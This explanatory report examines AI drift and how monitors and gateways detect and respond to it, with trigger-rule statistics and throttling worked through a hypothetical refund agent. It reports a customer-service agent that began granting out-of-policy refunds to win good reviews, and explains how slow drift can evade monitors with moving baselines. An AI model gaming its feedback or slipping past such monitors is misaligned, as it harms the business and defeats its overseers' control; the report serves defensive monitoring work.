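# Automatic responses to AI drift, and who enforces them

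## What drift is, and the three layers that can respond to it

AI drift is a change over time in an AI system's inputs, outputs or behaviour, relative to a recorded baseline. The baseline is the behaviour that the system's owner measured when approving it, such as how often a fraud model flagged honest customers or how often a chatbot handed a question to a person. A monitor is the component that keeps measuring after launch and reports a score. Some owners attach an automatic response to the score. If the system drifts enough, the response slows it down, removes some of its permissions, stops it or restores an earlier version. When a company builds on a model it rents from another company, at least three parties could carry out that response.

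TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean a loss of performance. The wider sense suits automatic responses better, because a monitor detects a change before people work out whether it did any harm. It also keeps attention on the baseline, which user complaints cannot replace because users' expectations can change too. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad grew by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters became harder to please.

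A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent, a model that can call software tools as well as write text, to handle refund requests. The agent runs on a vendor's model. Traffic between the shop and the model passes through a gateway, software that forwards requests, attaches the shop's instructions and controls which tools the agent may call. The agent handles 10,000 requests a day and, for simplicity, each one ends in a proposed refund. Normally 1% of the proposals, or 100 a day, break the shop's refund policy. After drift, 3% do, or 300 a day.

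### Four sources of drift

The rate could triple because the requests changed, which practitioners call data drift. TechTarget's example is a chatbot that used to handle up to 70% of product queries alone and now passes almost half to human agents because the company's product lines have changed. At the shop, many customers might return unwanted gifts without receipts in January. The agent may always have handled such cases badly, and now there are more of them.

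Concept drift occurs when the requests stay the same but the right answers change. For example, a fraud detector learns how legitimate customers spend, but inflation or travel changes their spending, and the detector starts to block honest people. The shop would have the same problem if it cut its return window from 60 days to 30 and nobody updated the agent. A monitor that checked only the incoming requests would not detect the problem.

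The shop can at least find traces of both in its own records. A change by the vendor is harder to spot, because the identifier a customer's software uses to call a hosted model can stay the same while the model behind it changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that one identifier, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, had pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers expose dated or versioned identifiers, and five document one that customers can pin to a fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version each changeable identifier currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety tests.

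Pinning a model version prevents only some drift. *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that a customer who calls "the model" is calling three things: the weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), the server software around them, and the safety policy that sets when filters refuse a request. A pinned identifier covers only the weights. The vendor can retune the other two under the same name, so an agent that worked on Tuesday may refuse ordinary requests on Thursday. The post gives no measurements, but Abraham and Bucknall likewise list filters, routing and vendor-side prompts among the things that can change without a new public identifier.

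*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) is the best attempt to count how often drift happens. It describes hourly requests to 189 model endpoints at 10 providers over more than four months, with a test for shifts in the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word. The test flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. There was no ground truth to check them against, though one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes were in open-weight models, which a customer might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights. One possible reason is that a host can serve the same weights at a different numerical precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed which precision it used.

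A deliberate improvement can also be drift. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers, without changing its name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own safety document shows that the updated model had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though lower rates than the August model. Its length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2. Two versions can also run under one name at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the August and July versions of two models by month of release, and the July versions still serve Codex, the company's coding product.

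The remaining source of drift is the agent itself. The same model acts differently when its system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), available tools, retrieved documents or memory change.

The supplier of the agent software may be the one who changes them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an account of how this went wrong in its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. On 26 March the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug kept clearing it at every later turn, which made the agent seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the account as quoted by the developer and blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and on 16 April added an instruction to keep replies short. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction,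 but broader tests then found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Willison notes that the models did not cause the problem, and the developers who used Claude Code had changed nothing either. Each fault affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the result looked like a patchy general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce it at first. Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, so a company that makes neither will have more trouble. Drift also has causes other than bugs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts into Grok, the chatbot on X.

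Feedback can change an agent's behavior even when nobody releases an update. TinyFish retells, at second hand, an IBM executive's story of a customer-service agent that granted a refund, received a good review, and then began granting refunds outside policy to get more good reviews. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) opens with what appears to be the same case. Review scores and satisfaction both rose, and the dashboard showed no problem because it didn't track the share of refunds that broke policy. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation by Rath of 847 agent workflows in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions. A simulation can't establish the rate in real deployments, but this one suggests that a quarterly review could come far too late.

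Comparing configurations catches part of this. *KYA* (2026) proposes storing a hash of an agent's declared definition. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text of the definition changes. If the current definition no longer matches the hash, the software lists the altered fields, such as the system prompt or a tool. According to the paper, the check misses a new vendor model under an old name, a tool that starts returning different data, and changes to the documents the agent retrieves from. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool starts returning the delivery date instead of the purchase date, with no change to the shop's code. The agent then counts the return window from a later day and approves late returns.

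Finding the source of drift matters because the remedies differ. For example, restoring last month's model won't fix errors caused by a shortened return window. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the mix of inputs, the version of the retrieval index, approvals for prompt changes, and a fingerprint of the vendor's model and host. The shop could then compare the day the refunds went wrong with the dates of other changes. The tianpan.co post also suggests running a fixed set of test prompts every day. Because the prompts stay the same, a shift in the answers suggests the vendor is the source, provided the shop sends the prompts straight to the model without its own tools or memory.

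### The vendor, the composition layer and the application

Three layers can respond to drift. The model vendor is the company that trains or serves the model and controls its weights and serving system. The composition layer is the software that connects the model to prompts, tools, memory and other models, along with that software's operator. The application layer is the product or business process that uses the output, along with the organisation that owns it.

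| Layer | In the refund example | What its operator can see | What its operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The company whose model the shop rents | Weights, filters, internal routing, traffic from many customers | Model version, filters, limits on an account |
| Composition layer | The gateway and whoever runs it | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, replies | Choice of model, prompt, tool permissions, rate of requests |
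| Application layer | The shop's refund desk and payment process | Refund policy, orders, payments, complaints | Whether a proposal becomes a payment, when staff must approve, whether to use the agent at all |

No party in that table has all the information. The vendor knows that it swapped the model last night, but has no record of whether a customer posted the parcel back. The gateway's operator can see a call to refund £80, but often doesn't know whether £80 was due. The shop can find out whether it was due, but may still not know why the agent changed, because no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses in its responses which internal route served a request.

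"Composition layer" has no settled definition. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use it for pipelines that depend on third-party components no single audit can fully examine. In their example, a hedge fund trades on news using a licensed model that turns text into numbers. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alert fires because no single component has broken. Abraham and Bucknall put prompts, filters, retrieval and routing in a "system layer", much of which the vendor may run itself. Others use "framework layer" or "intervention layer" to mean roughly the same thing.

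The role can be filled by gateways, which forward and filter traffic, by orchestrators, which sequence model and tool calls, or by agent platforms, which tend to combine both functions with memory and hosting. All three sit between the model and its effects, which is the main argument for putting enforcement there. One company can occupy two layers. Anthropic supplies both Claude and Claude Code, and a company that writes its own gateway runs both the composition layer and the application. It is therefore safer to ask who controls a given function than to rely on what a company calls itself.

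What the operator can see also depends on the software. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for governing agents while they run, notes that frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI let outside code observe each step, including plans and memory reads. Thin wrappers around a vendor's interface expose mainly the actions. An operator using a thin wrapper would see the refund call but not the plan that led to it.

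### From a score to an effect

Suppose the shop's monitor checks a sample of proposed refunds against the refund policy and finds that 3% break it, up from a baseline of 1%. For this score to change anything, a decision point has to combine it with a policy and issue an instruction such as allow, restrict or stop. It does this once the score amounts to a breach, which usually means the score has stayed past a threshold for a set time. An enforcement point then has to apply the instruction somewhere in the live path, which is the route a request takes to have an effect. In the shop, the gateway could be the enforcement point and hold every call to the payment tool until a clerk approves it. This change to the running system is the intervention. The decision and enforcement points, with the people who run them, make up the enforcement layer.

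Even if the gateway holds the agent's calls, an agent with its own key to the payment service can still issue refunds directly. An article from ISACA, the professional association for IT audit and security, therefore places enforcement points at several stages: retrieval, tool calls, the assembly of a reply, and outbound actions.

The same article describes the common failure as "instrumentation without intervention". Companies score risk and detect anomalies, but the work proceeds anyway because nobody has built an enforcement point into the live path. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, unsupported by a survey. The average company may do even less, since TechTarget cites a 2025 Pacific.ai survey in which only 48% of organisations reported monitoring their production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse.

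A drift score describes a rate over many requests, so a monitor can compute it from copied logs, and its builders never have to touch the route that live requests take to the payment tool. This makes it easy to build a monitor that detects drift but can't enforce anything, because enforcement has to act on the live requests.

Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how far blocking violations can lag behind detecting them. They had a language model generate 1,033 synthetic agent scenarios and used another instance to judge three governance setups on them. One setup, which joined OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting software traces, to a policy engine, detected 94% of violations but blocked under 12% of attempts while they were running. MI9, the researchers' own design, detected nearly all of them and blocked 58%. The exact percentages deserve little trust because the traces were invented,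 a language model was the judge, and the researchers were testing their own design. Still, all three setups blocked far fewer violations than they detected, including MI9, which was built to intervene.

Suppose the shop's monitor is accurate and quick, but its only output is an email that a manager reads the next morning. In the 24 hours before the manager reads it, the agent proposes 300 refunds that break policy, 200 more than on a normal day, and the gateway passes all of them to the payment tool.

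## How a monitor decides that a breach has occurred

Suppose the shop replaces the manager's morning email with an automatic hold at the gateway, so that after a breach every refund waits for a clerk. The shop now has to write down what counts as a breach. The rule has to trigger often enough to keep the shop from paying refunds it doesn't owe, but if it triggers too easily, clerks will spend their day checking refunds from an agent that is working properly, and somebody will eventually switch the rule off.

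### The parts of a trigger rule

A trigger rule consists of five choices. The statistic is the number the monitor computes, here the share of proposed refunds that break policy. The baseline is the approved rate of 1%. The window is the stretch of traffic used in each calculation. The threshold is the value beyond which a result counts as abnormal, and the duration is how long the result must stay abnormal before the monitor reports a breach.

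*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes an alarm as the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far rises above a limit. Raising the limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection, so the limit alone is a poor guide to how good a rule is. The average time between false alarms when nothing has changed and the average delay in detecting a change are more useful. Engineers call both average run lengths. Documentation from SAS, a statistics software company, defines the term as the expected number of samples before the rule signals, which should be long in a healthy process and short in a shifted one.

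The simplest rule counts violations in a window. If v of n proposals break policy, the rule fires when v/n exceeds the threshold c. If each proposal breaks policy with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a window fires is

P(fire) = Σ C(n, v) · pᵛ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵛ, summed from v = m to v = n

where m is the smallest count above c·n, and C(n, v) is the number of ways to pick v proposals out of n.

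Suppose the shop's monitor checks all 10,000 proposals a day in 20 separate windows of 500. A window fires when more than 2% of its proposals are violations, which means 11 or more. At the baseline violation rate of 1%, a window contains 5 violations on average and has a 1.32% chance of firing. If the rate drifts to 3%, the average rises to 15 and the chance of firing rises to 88.5%.

### Why repeated checks multiply false alarms

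The monitor tests 20 windows a day, each with a 1.32% chance of a false alarm, so the shop should expect 0.265 false alarms a day, or one every 3.8 days. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.0132)²⁰, or 23%, and over a week it is 85%. If the shop applied the conventional 5% significance level to each window, it would average one false alarm a day.

Requiring two windows in a row to fire greatly reduces false alarms. If a single window fires with probability a, the average wait for two in a row is (1 + a)/a² windows, which for a healthy agent is 5,777 windows, or 289 days. But the rule also detects drift more slowly. If drift begins at the start of a window, the single-window rule takes 565 requests on average to fire, and the two-window rule takes 1,203. During the extra wait, the drifted agent issues about 13 more policy-breaking refunds than a healthy one would. The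 clerks avoid around 95 false alarms a year, so the delay is worth accepting unless the refunds are very large.

All of this depends on proposals being independent, and real ones often aren't. Suppose they came in pairs that always had the same outcome, because customers tend to return two items from one order. The average rate would still be 1%, but the chance of a false alarm in each window would rise to 4.1%. The single-window rule would then fire falsely 0.82 times a day, and the two-window rule once in 31 days instead of 289. If a faulty product caused a rush of bad refunds all afternoon, the second window would add little evidence to the first. Xie expects dependence to be normal for language models, because users react to earlier answers and tool results feed into later ones.

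### Adding up the evidence

Counting by windows also throws information away. Ten violations in each of two successive windows would never trigger the shop's rule, although 20 in 1,000 is twice the baseline rate. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

The increment xₜ is the logarithm of how much more likely the latest outcome is under drift than under the baseline. For a violation it is log(0.03/0.01), or 1.099, and for a clean refund it is log(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204. Dividing both by 0.0204 makes the score easy to keep by hand, since each violation then adds about 54 points and each clean refund subtracts one. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of clean refunds can't offset a later rise in violations. On average, the score loses 0.45 points per request at the baseline rate, which keeps it near zero,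 and gains 0.65 per request after drift.

The table compares the three rules under the same assumption of independence, with the CUSUM alarm set at 500 points and its score starting from zero.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after drift to 3% | Policy-breaking refunds above the normal number before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window of 500 above 2% | 3.8 days | 565 requests (1 h 21 min) | 11 |
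| Two windows in a row above 2% | 289 days | 1,203 requests (2 h 53 min) | 24 |
| CUSUM at 500 points | 394 days | 724 requests (1 h 44 min) | 14 |

CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the two-window rule and detects drift much sooner. Its advantage shrinks when the real drift is smaller than it was designed to detect. If the rate only doubled to 2%, CUSUM would take about 2,800 requests to detect the change and the two-window rule about 4,100.

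The same principle works within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors that check a model's output token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) to find where it starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM built on learned scores took 11 to 13 tokens to fire, compared with 31 for a detector that judged each token separately. The CUSUM figure excludes the cases it missed.

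According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), setting the alarm threshold h to the natural logarithm of γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. The shop's threshold of 500 points corresponds to an h of about 10.2, which guarantees an average of only about 27,000 requests, or less than three days. The calculated average is 394 days, so a shop that used the guarantee to choose h would set it far too high and detect drift late.

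*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a test that caps the chance of any false alarm over a whole run of yes-or-no outcomes, however often the operator looks. The outcomes don't need to be independent, but the chance of a violation must stay at or below the baseline at every step, whatever the earlier outcomes were. The paired refunds would fail this condition, because if the first refund in a pair breaks policy, the second is certain to break it too.

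In practice, the best way to set the alarm threshold is to replay traffic from a period without drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for monitors of long conversations. It picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of unchanged streams with any alarm within a set limit. This accounts for repeated checks, and also for dependence if the replayed traffic resembles live traffic. The shop would need many weeks of clean records to do the same for an alarm it wants to see less than once a year.

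### A baseline that moves

The calculations so far compare the agent with a fixed baseline of 1%. An agent that learns will move away from any fixed baseline, and some of that change is what its owner wanted. The obvious remedy is to compare the agent with its own recent behaviour.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested two ways of setting a monitor's reference average. They simulated a group of five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number and raised an alarm when that number moved more than k standard deviations from the reference average. When the reference was fixed early in the run, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. These mostly disappeared when the reference covered the latest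 200 steps.

The researchers then had one agent start giving a fixed rogue reply in up to 75% of its answers. When the change took 10 steps, the monitor with the moving reference detected it immediately. When it took 800 steps, the reference moved with the agent and the score stayed mostly inside the band, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their 100 repeated trials of each attack used a simple stand-in for the language model, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact rates.

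If the shop's share of bad refunds rose by 0.02 percentage points a day, it would go from 1% to 3% in 100 days. The average of the previous 30 days would trail the current rate by only about 0.3 points, so a rule that fired at one point above that average would miss the drift, although the rate had tripled. The shop should keep the approved baseline as an outer limit, use recent behaviour as an additional check for sudden changes, and reset the baseline only after a person has approved the new behaviour.

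An agent's behaviour sometimes shifts because its task has changed. Wang and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues and adopt a new one only when the agent's declared change of goal fits its observed behaviour. They compare counts of events and tool calls using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and quantities such as response times using a rank test. A new goal has no history, so they borrow a baseline from a similar goal or start with conservative thresholds.

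### One threshold for review and another for quarantine

A single threshold requires the same evidence for a minor response as for a disruptive one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a design for financial firms that sets a separate standard of evidence for each. The monitor converts each piece of an agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It averages the vectors from approved runs to form a baseline and averages those from the latest 100 live runs for comparison. The drift score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

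A score between the threshold δ and 1.5δ raises a soft flag, and a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. A score above 1.5δ raises a hard flag and quarantines the agent, along with the agents that depend on it. A soft flag becomes a hard one if nobody resolves it within 2, 5 or 14 days, with the shortest limit for the riskiest agents. At the threshold used for those agents, 5% of healthy windows raise a soft flag, so a false alarm on a Friday evening could lead to quarantine if nobody resolves it over the weekend.

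Seven of the 17 agents in the simulation received a large artificial shift. All seven scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times δ and received hard flags, while the ten healthy agents scored between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 times δ. A small shift would probably separate the two groups less clearly. The vectors were synthetic, and no agent scored in the soft band, so the simulation didn't test the review stage that distinguishes the design.

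For the riskiest agents, the baseline averages 500 approved runs and the live score averages 100. A common shortcut sets the threshold δ by splitting the 500 runs into halves and measuring how far apart the halves fall by chance. This makes δ too low, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. The variance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in calibration and to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in live use, so a healthy agent scores about 50% higher than the calibration implies. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that the shortcut flagged roughly 90% of healthy agents in the riskiest tier when it should have flagged 5%. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 during calibration fixed the problem.

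The refund monitor can fail in the same way. Over a full day of 10,000 proposals, a healthy agent exceeds a rate of 1.17% only about 5% of the time. If an engineer applied the daily report's threshold to windows of 500 proposals, 38% of healthy windows would trigger the monitor.

### Predicting a violation from the agent's state

The rules above detect a change in a rate, which takes hundreds of requests. Other monitors try to stop an individual run before it does harm. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses "drift" to mean a series of steps within one task that look harmless separately but add up to a violation. For example, an agent might read customer records, save a summary and then email it to an outsider.

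The SafetyDrift monitor records three things: the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These give 60 possible states, which fixed rules sort into five risk levels from safe to violated. From 285 recorded runs, the researchers estimated how often an agent moves from each level to each of the others in a single step. Applying those probabilities repeatedly gives the chance of a violation within, say, five steps. In research and communication tasks, the chance from the second-lowest level was 85%. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level. During a run, the monitor looks up the chance for the current state and task type, and intervenes if it is above a threshold.

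In 72 test runs, SafetyDrift flagged 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation occurred. It also wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones.

These figures look less impressive next to the violation rates for each task type. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged all research, communication and data-handling runs by task type alone would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full data set (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The published results therefore don't show that tracking the agent's state improves detection. Tracking may still improve timing, since the agent can finish its harmless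 early steps before the monitor intervenes.

Another weakness is that SafetyDrift labels any irreversible network call a violation if the agent has already touched sensitive data, whether or not the data left the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent would count as a violator even if it removed the private details before sending an email.

More than half of the test runs contained violations, but at the shop 1% of proposals normally do. At that 1% rate, a day of 10,000 runs would produce about 95 correct flags and 1,165 false ones, given the published detection and false-alarm rates. A shop could tolerate that if each flag used a second of computing time, but not if each flag stopped a customer's refund.

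### An alert that fires on noise

*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) provides an alert algorithm for live use, but the arithmetic shows why nobody should connect it to an automatic response. For each incoming prompt, the algorithm collects 50 responses from the model, and a classifier sorts them into five categories, such as helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, or wrongly refused. The algorithm then computes the entropy of the distribution, S = −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of responses in each category. Entropy is zero when all 50 responses fall into one category and rises as they spread out. If S differs from its value on the previous prompt by more than 0.001 nats (entropy units using natural logarithms), the algorithm raises an alert and calls for retraining.

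With 50 responses, the score S can't change by as little as the threshold of 0.001 when it is near a healthy value. S is 0.098 if 49 responses fall into one category and one into another, and 0.168 if the split is 48 to 2. Changing one label therefore moves the score by 0.07, which is 70 times the threshold.

A model that never changes and gives an odd response 2% of the time, always in the same category, would still trigger frequent calls for retraining. The number of odd responses would differ between two successive prompts 69% of the time, and each difference sets off the alert. Fadli reports a spread of ±0.03 nats for well-aligned models, which is 30 times the threshold. The algorithm declares a window of 100 interactions but never uses it. Averaging over that window would cut the random variation to about 0.008 nats, still eight times the threshold.

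The algorithm also has faults that more data wouldn't fix. It compares each prompt's score with the previous prompt's, so a hard question after an easy one can look like drift. The previous score starts at zero, so any mixed result on the first prompt raises an alert. The algorithm uses the absolute difference, so it also raises an alert when entropy falls, although the paper's stability condition concerns only a rise. Entropy also measures only how mixed the responses are, so a model that gave 50 harmful responses out of 50 would score zero, the same as a perfect one.

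### When a real change is harmless

A better-calibrated alarm can still fire on a change that hurts nobody. The shop's monitor receives 300,000 proposals over 30 days, so it can estimate the rate of bad refunds with a standard error of 0.018 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 1.05% would be statistically significant at the 1% level, but would mean only five more bad refunds a day. A change in the length of customers' messages might be even easier to detect and have no effect on refunds. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction for detectors of reasoning errors, which can be statistically valid but still fail to find real mistakes if their labels or their definition of "no change" are wrong.

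The shop should therefore start by deciding how much money it can afford to lose to bad refunds. If it can accept 50 additional bad refunds a day but not 200, the rule should rarely fire when the bad-refund rate is 1.5% and reliably fire when it is 3%. Those two requirements determine the window and threshold.

A small average change can also hide a serious local one. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, studied software that screens online comments for toxicity. Their trigger fires if any one of seven measures exceeds its threshold. One measure compares the overall text with the baseline, and the others track identity-based attacks, the model's uncertainty, its estimates of toxicity and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. On later comments from the data set used for training, the overall text measure reached only 0.078, so it would not have fired the trigger on its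 own at its threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments with identity-based attacks had risen by 3.25 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.23 points, both above their thresholds of 0.5.

Under an any-monitor rule, false alarms add up across measures as well as over time. If seven independent measures each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 6.8% per check. Xin and colleagues tested the trigger only on data that had shifted, so their experiments don't show its false-alarm rate. They describe the thresholds as operating choices. A company that adopts the rule would have to calibrate all seven thresholds together on its own unchanged traffic.

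### When the correct answer arrives late

Missed toxic comments are hard to measure in practice because somebody has to know which comments were toxic. The shop can check a refund against its written policy at once, but it may not learn for 14 days whether the customer posted the parcel back. If drift made the agent approve an extra 200 refunds a day for goods that customers never return, the shop would pay 2,800 of these refunds before finding out that the first parcels were missing.

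A random audit shortens the wait. If staff look up the tracking records for 100 refunds a day, the single-window rule still needs 565 checked refunds on average, assuming the same rates of 1% and 3%. That takes 5.65 days and lets through about 1,130 additional wrong refunds. The window of 500 covers five days of traffic instead of 72 minutes. The sample has to be random because complaints and obvious frauds surface first and would make the early results look worse than the rest. For the same reason, when the full answers arrive, the shop should group refunds by date and compare each group with earlier groups at the same age.

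Until then, the monitor can use indirect signals. Xin and colleagues suggest disagreement between models, high-risk words, weak automatic labels and signals specific to the policy. The shop might track how often the agent approves a refund without a tracking number. Such a signal is useful only if it changes before the true error rate does. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* sets a strict version of this test, counting a signal as an early warning only if it fires before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, keeps its false-alarm rate on unchanged data, and does both across different models.

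An indirect signal also justifies a weaker response than a confirmed error does. Wang and colleagues treat drift as a risk factor that can prompt closer monitoring or a review of permissions, not as a violation in itself. If refunds without tracking numbers jump at the shop, those refunds could go to a clerk while the agent keeps handling the rest.

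## Throttling, restricting and handing over to people

Holding every refund for a clerk after a breach is expensive. If each check takes four minutes, a clerk can do 120 in an eight-hour shift, so the shop would need 84 clerks to keep up with 10,000 refunds a day. Milder responses let the agent keep working but limit how many requests it handles, how much money it can move or which tools it can use. Each of these limits also delays some refunds that customers are owed.

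### Rate limits

Throttling means limiting how many requests or actions a system may carry out in a given time. A common method is the token bucket. The tokens are permits, unrelated to the pieces of text that language models process. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. When a request arrives, the gateway updates the number of tokens k, using the time Δt since the last update:

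k ← min(b, k + r·Δt)

If k is at least 1, the gateway subtracts one token and passes the request. Otherwise it rejects or delays the request. In any period of length t, at most b + r·t requests can pass.

Suppose the shop responds to a breach by cutting the agent's traffic to a tenth. It sets r to 1,000 tokens a day, or one every 86 seconds, and b to 20, so that a few customers who write at the same moment don't have to wait. At most 61 requests can pass in the first hour, compared with 417 normally. The limit applies from the next request, and the shop can use it before knowing what went wrong.

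Once the initial 20 tokens are gone, bad refunds fall from 12.5 an hour to 1.25. But the throttle slows all requests, so it delays 8,730 valid refunds a day to prevent 270 bad ones, or about 32 valid refunds delayed for each bad one prevented. If the delayed requests wait in a queue, the agent will make the same mistakes when it handles them later, unless somebody has repaired the agent by then.

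The refund agent also needs its own rate limit. *Graceful degradation and configuration management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that when several agents share one quota, a busy background agent can cause throttling across the others.

### A throttle also slows the monitor

At a tenth of the traffic, a window of 500 proposals takes 12 hours to fill instead of 1.2. The single-window rule needed 565 requests on average to detect drift to 3%, which would take 13.6 hours instead of 81 minutes. This delay is a serious problem if the shop throttles early, on weak evidence, and then waits for the monitor to confirm the drift.

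It also delays recovery. After an engineer changes the agent's instructions, the shop needs to know whether the change worked. An agent that still broke policy 3% of the time would have an 11.5% chance of passing one window without triggering the rule. Requiring the agent to pass two windows would cut that chance to 1.3%, but the shop would have to wait a full day.

A throttle could be lifted by mistake if the rule counts violations over a period of time instead of over a number of proposals. If the shop had defined a breach as 11 violations in 72 minutes, rather than 11 in 500 proposals, the throttle would reduce the expected count from 15 to 1.5. The alarm would stop, and an automatic release would restore full traffic to an agent that was still drifting. The alarm would then fire again, and the cycle would repeat.

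The simplest remedy is to throttle payments instead of proposals. The agent still proposes all 10,000 refunds, the monitor checks them against the policy, and the gateway passes only 1,000 to the payment tool. The shop pays the vendor for 9,000 proposals that it doesn't act on immediately, but the monitor gets as much evidence as before. This doesn't work for errors that appear only after payment, such as a parcel that never arrives.

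Another remedy is to replay test cases. The shop could keep 500 past requests with known correct answers and run them through the agent, using a dummy payment tool that records calls without moving money. At one request every five seconds, this would take about 42 minutes. Because the requests are the same each time, the results also vary less by chance than those from live traffic.

Replays can't detect a change in what customers ask for, such as a rush of gift returns in January, unless the shop keeps adding recent requests to the replays. Dummy tools that return recorded order data can also hide a fault in the real order-lookup tool, such as returning delivery dates instead of purchase dates. The shop should let the agent call the real lookup tool and use dummies only for tools that change something.

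### When the rate limiter fails

Live requests pass through a rate limiter, so a fault in it can stop legitimate work. OpenAI (2026) traces an outage on 2 June 2026 to a configuration change that made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared backend. The repeated connections used up capacity and disrupted other services, including one that supported rate limiting for Codex. OpenAI's systems then treated Codex requests as if customers had exceeded their limits and rejected them with HTTP 429, the standard code for too many requests. The disruption began at about 9:46 pm Pacific time, and a temporary fix had restored Codex by about 10:35 pm.

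The rate limiter failed closed, so traffic stopped when the enforcement layer was unavailable. If it had failed open, Codex would have kept working without limits. But a company that relies on a throttle to contain a drifting agent would then lose its protection, so neither setting is safe for every kind of request.

The error code was also misleading. A 429 normally means that software should slow down and try again, but techtrenches.dev, an engineering blog, points out that software following that rule would have kept waiting on a broken route. The blog recommends backing off only when the customer can connect the 429 to its own quota. An unexplained burst of 429s across several accounts is a reason to investigate and reroute.

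Later that month, some Codex users found their usage limits running out faster than expected. OpenAI said the impact was limited and attributed some of the reports to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly rate-limited certain accounts. According to Pulsetic's copy of the log, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026), the incident lasted from 26 to 29 June, and OpenAI took more than six hours to announce the cause. A false positive in an automatic response can therefore last much longer than an outage, because most customers still get normal service.

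### Spending and value caps

A rate limit counts a £5 refund and a £500 refund as one request each. A spending cap limits the total amount of money instead. The token bucket works for this too, if each refund takes one token per pound.

If the average refund is £40, the shop normally pays out £400,000 a day. A daily cap of £440,000 would protect it against a sudden large error. For example, if the agent misplaced a decimal point and began issuing refunds of £4,000, it would reach the cap after 110 refunds, or about 16 minutes. The agent would then have to refuse every customer until the next day.

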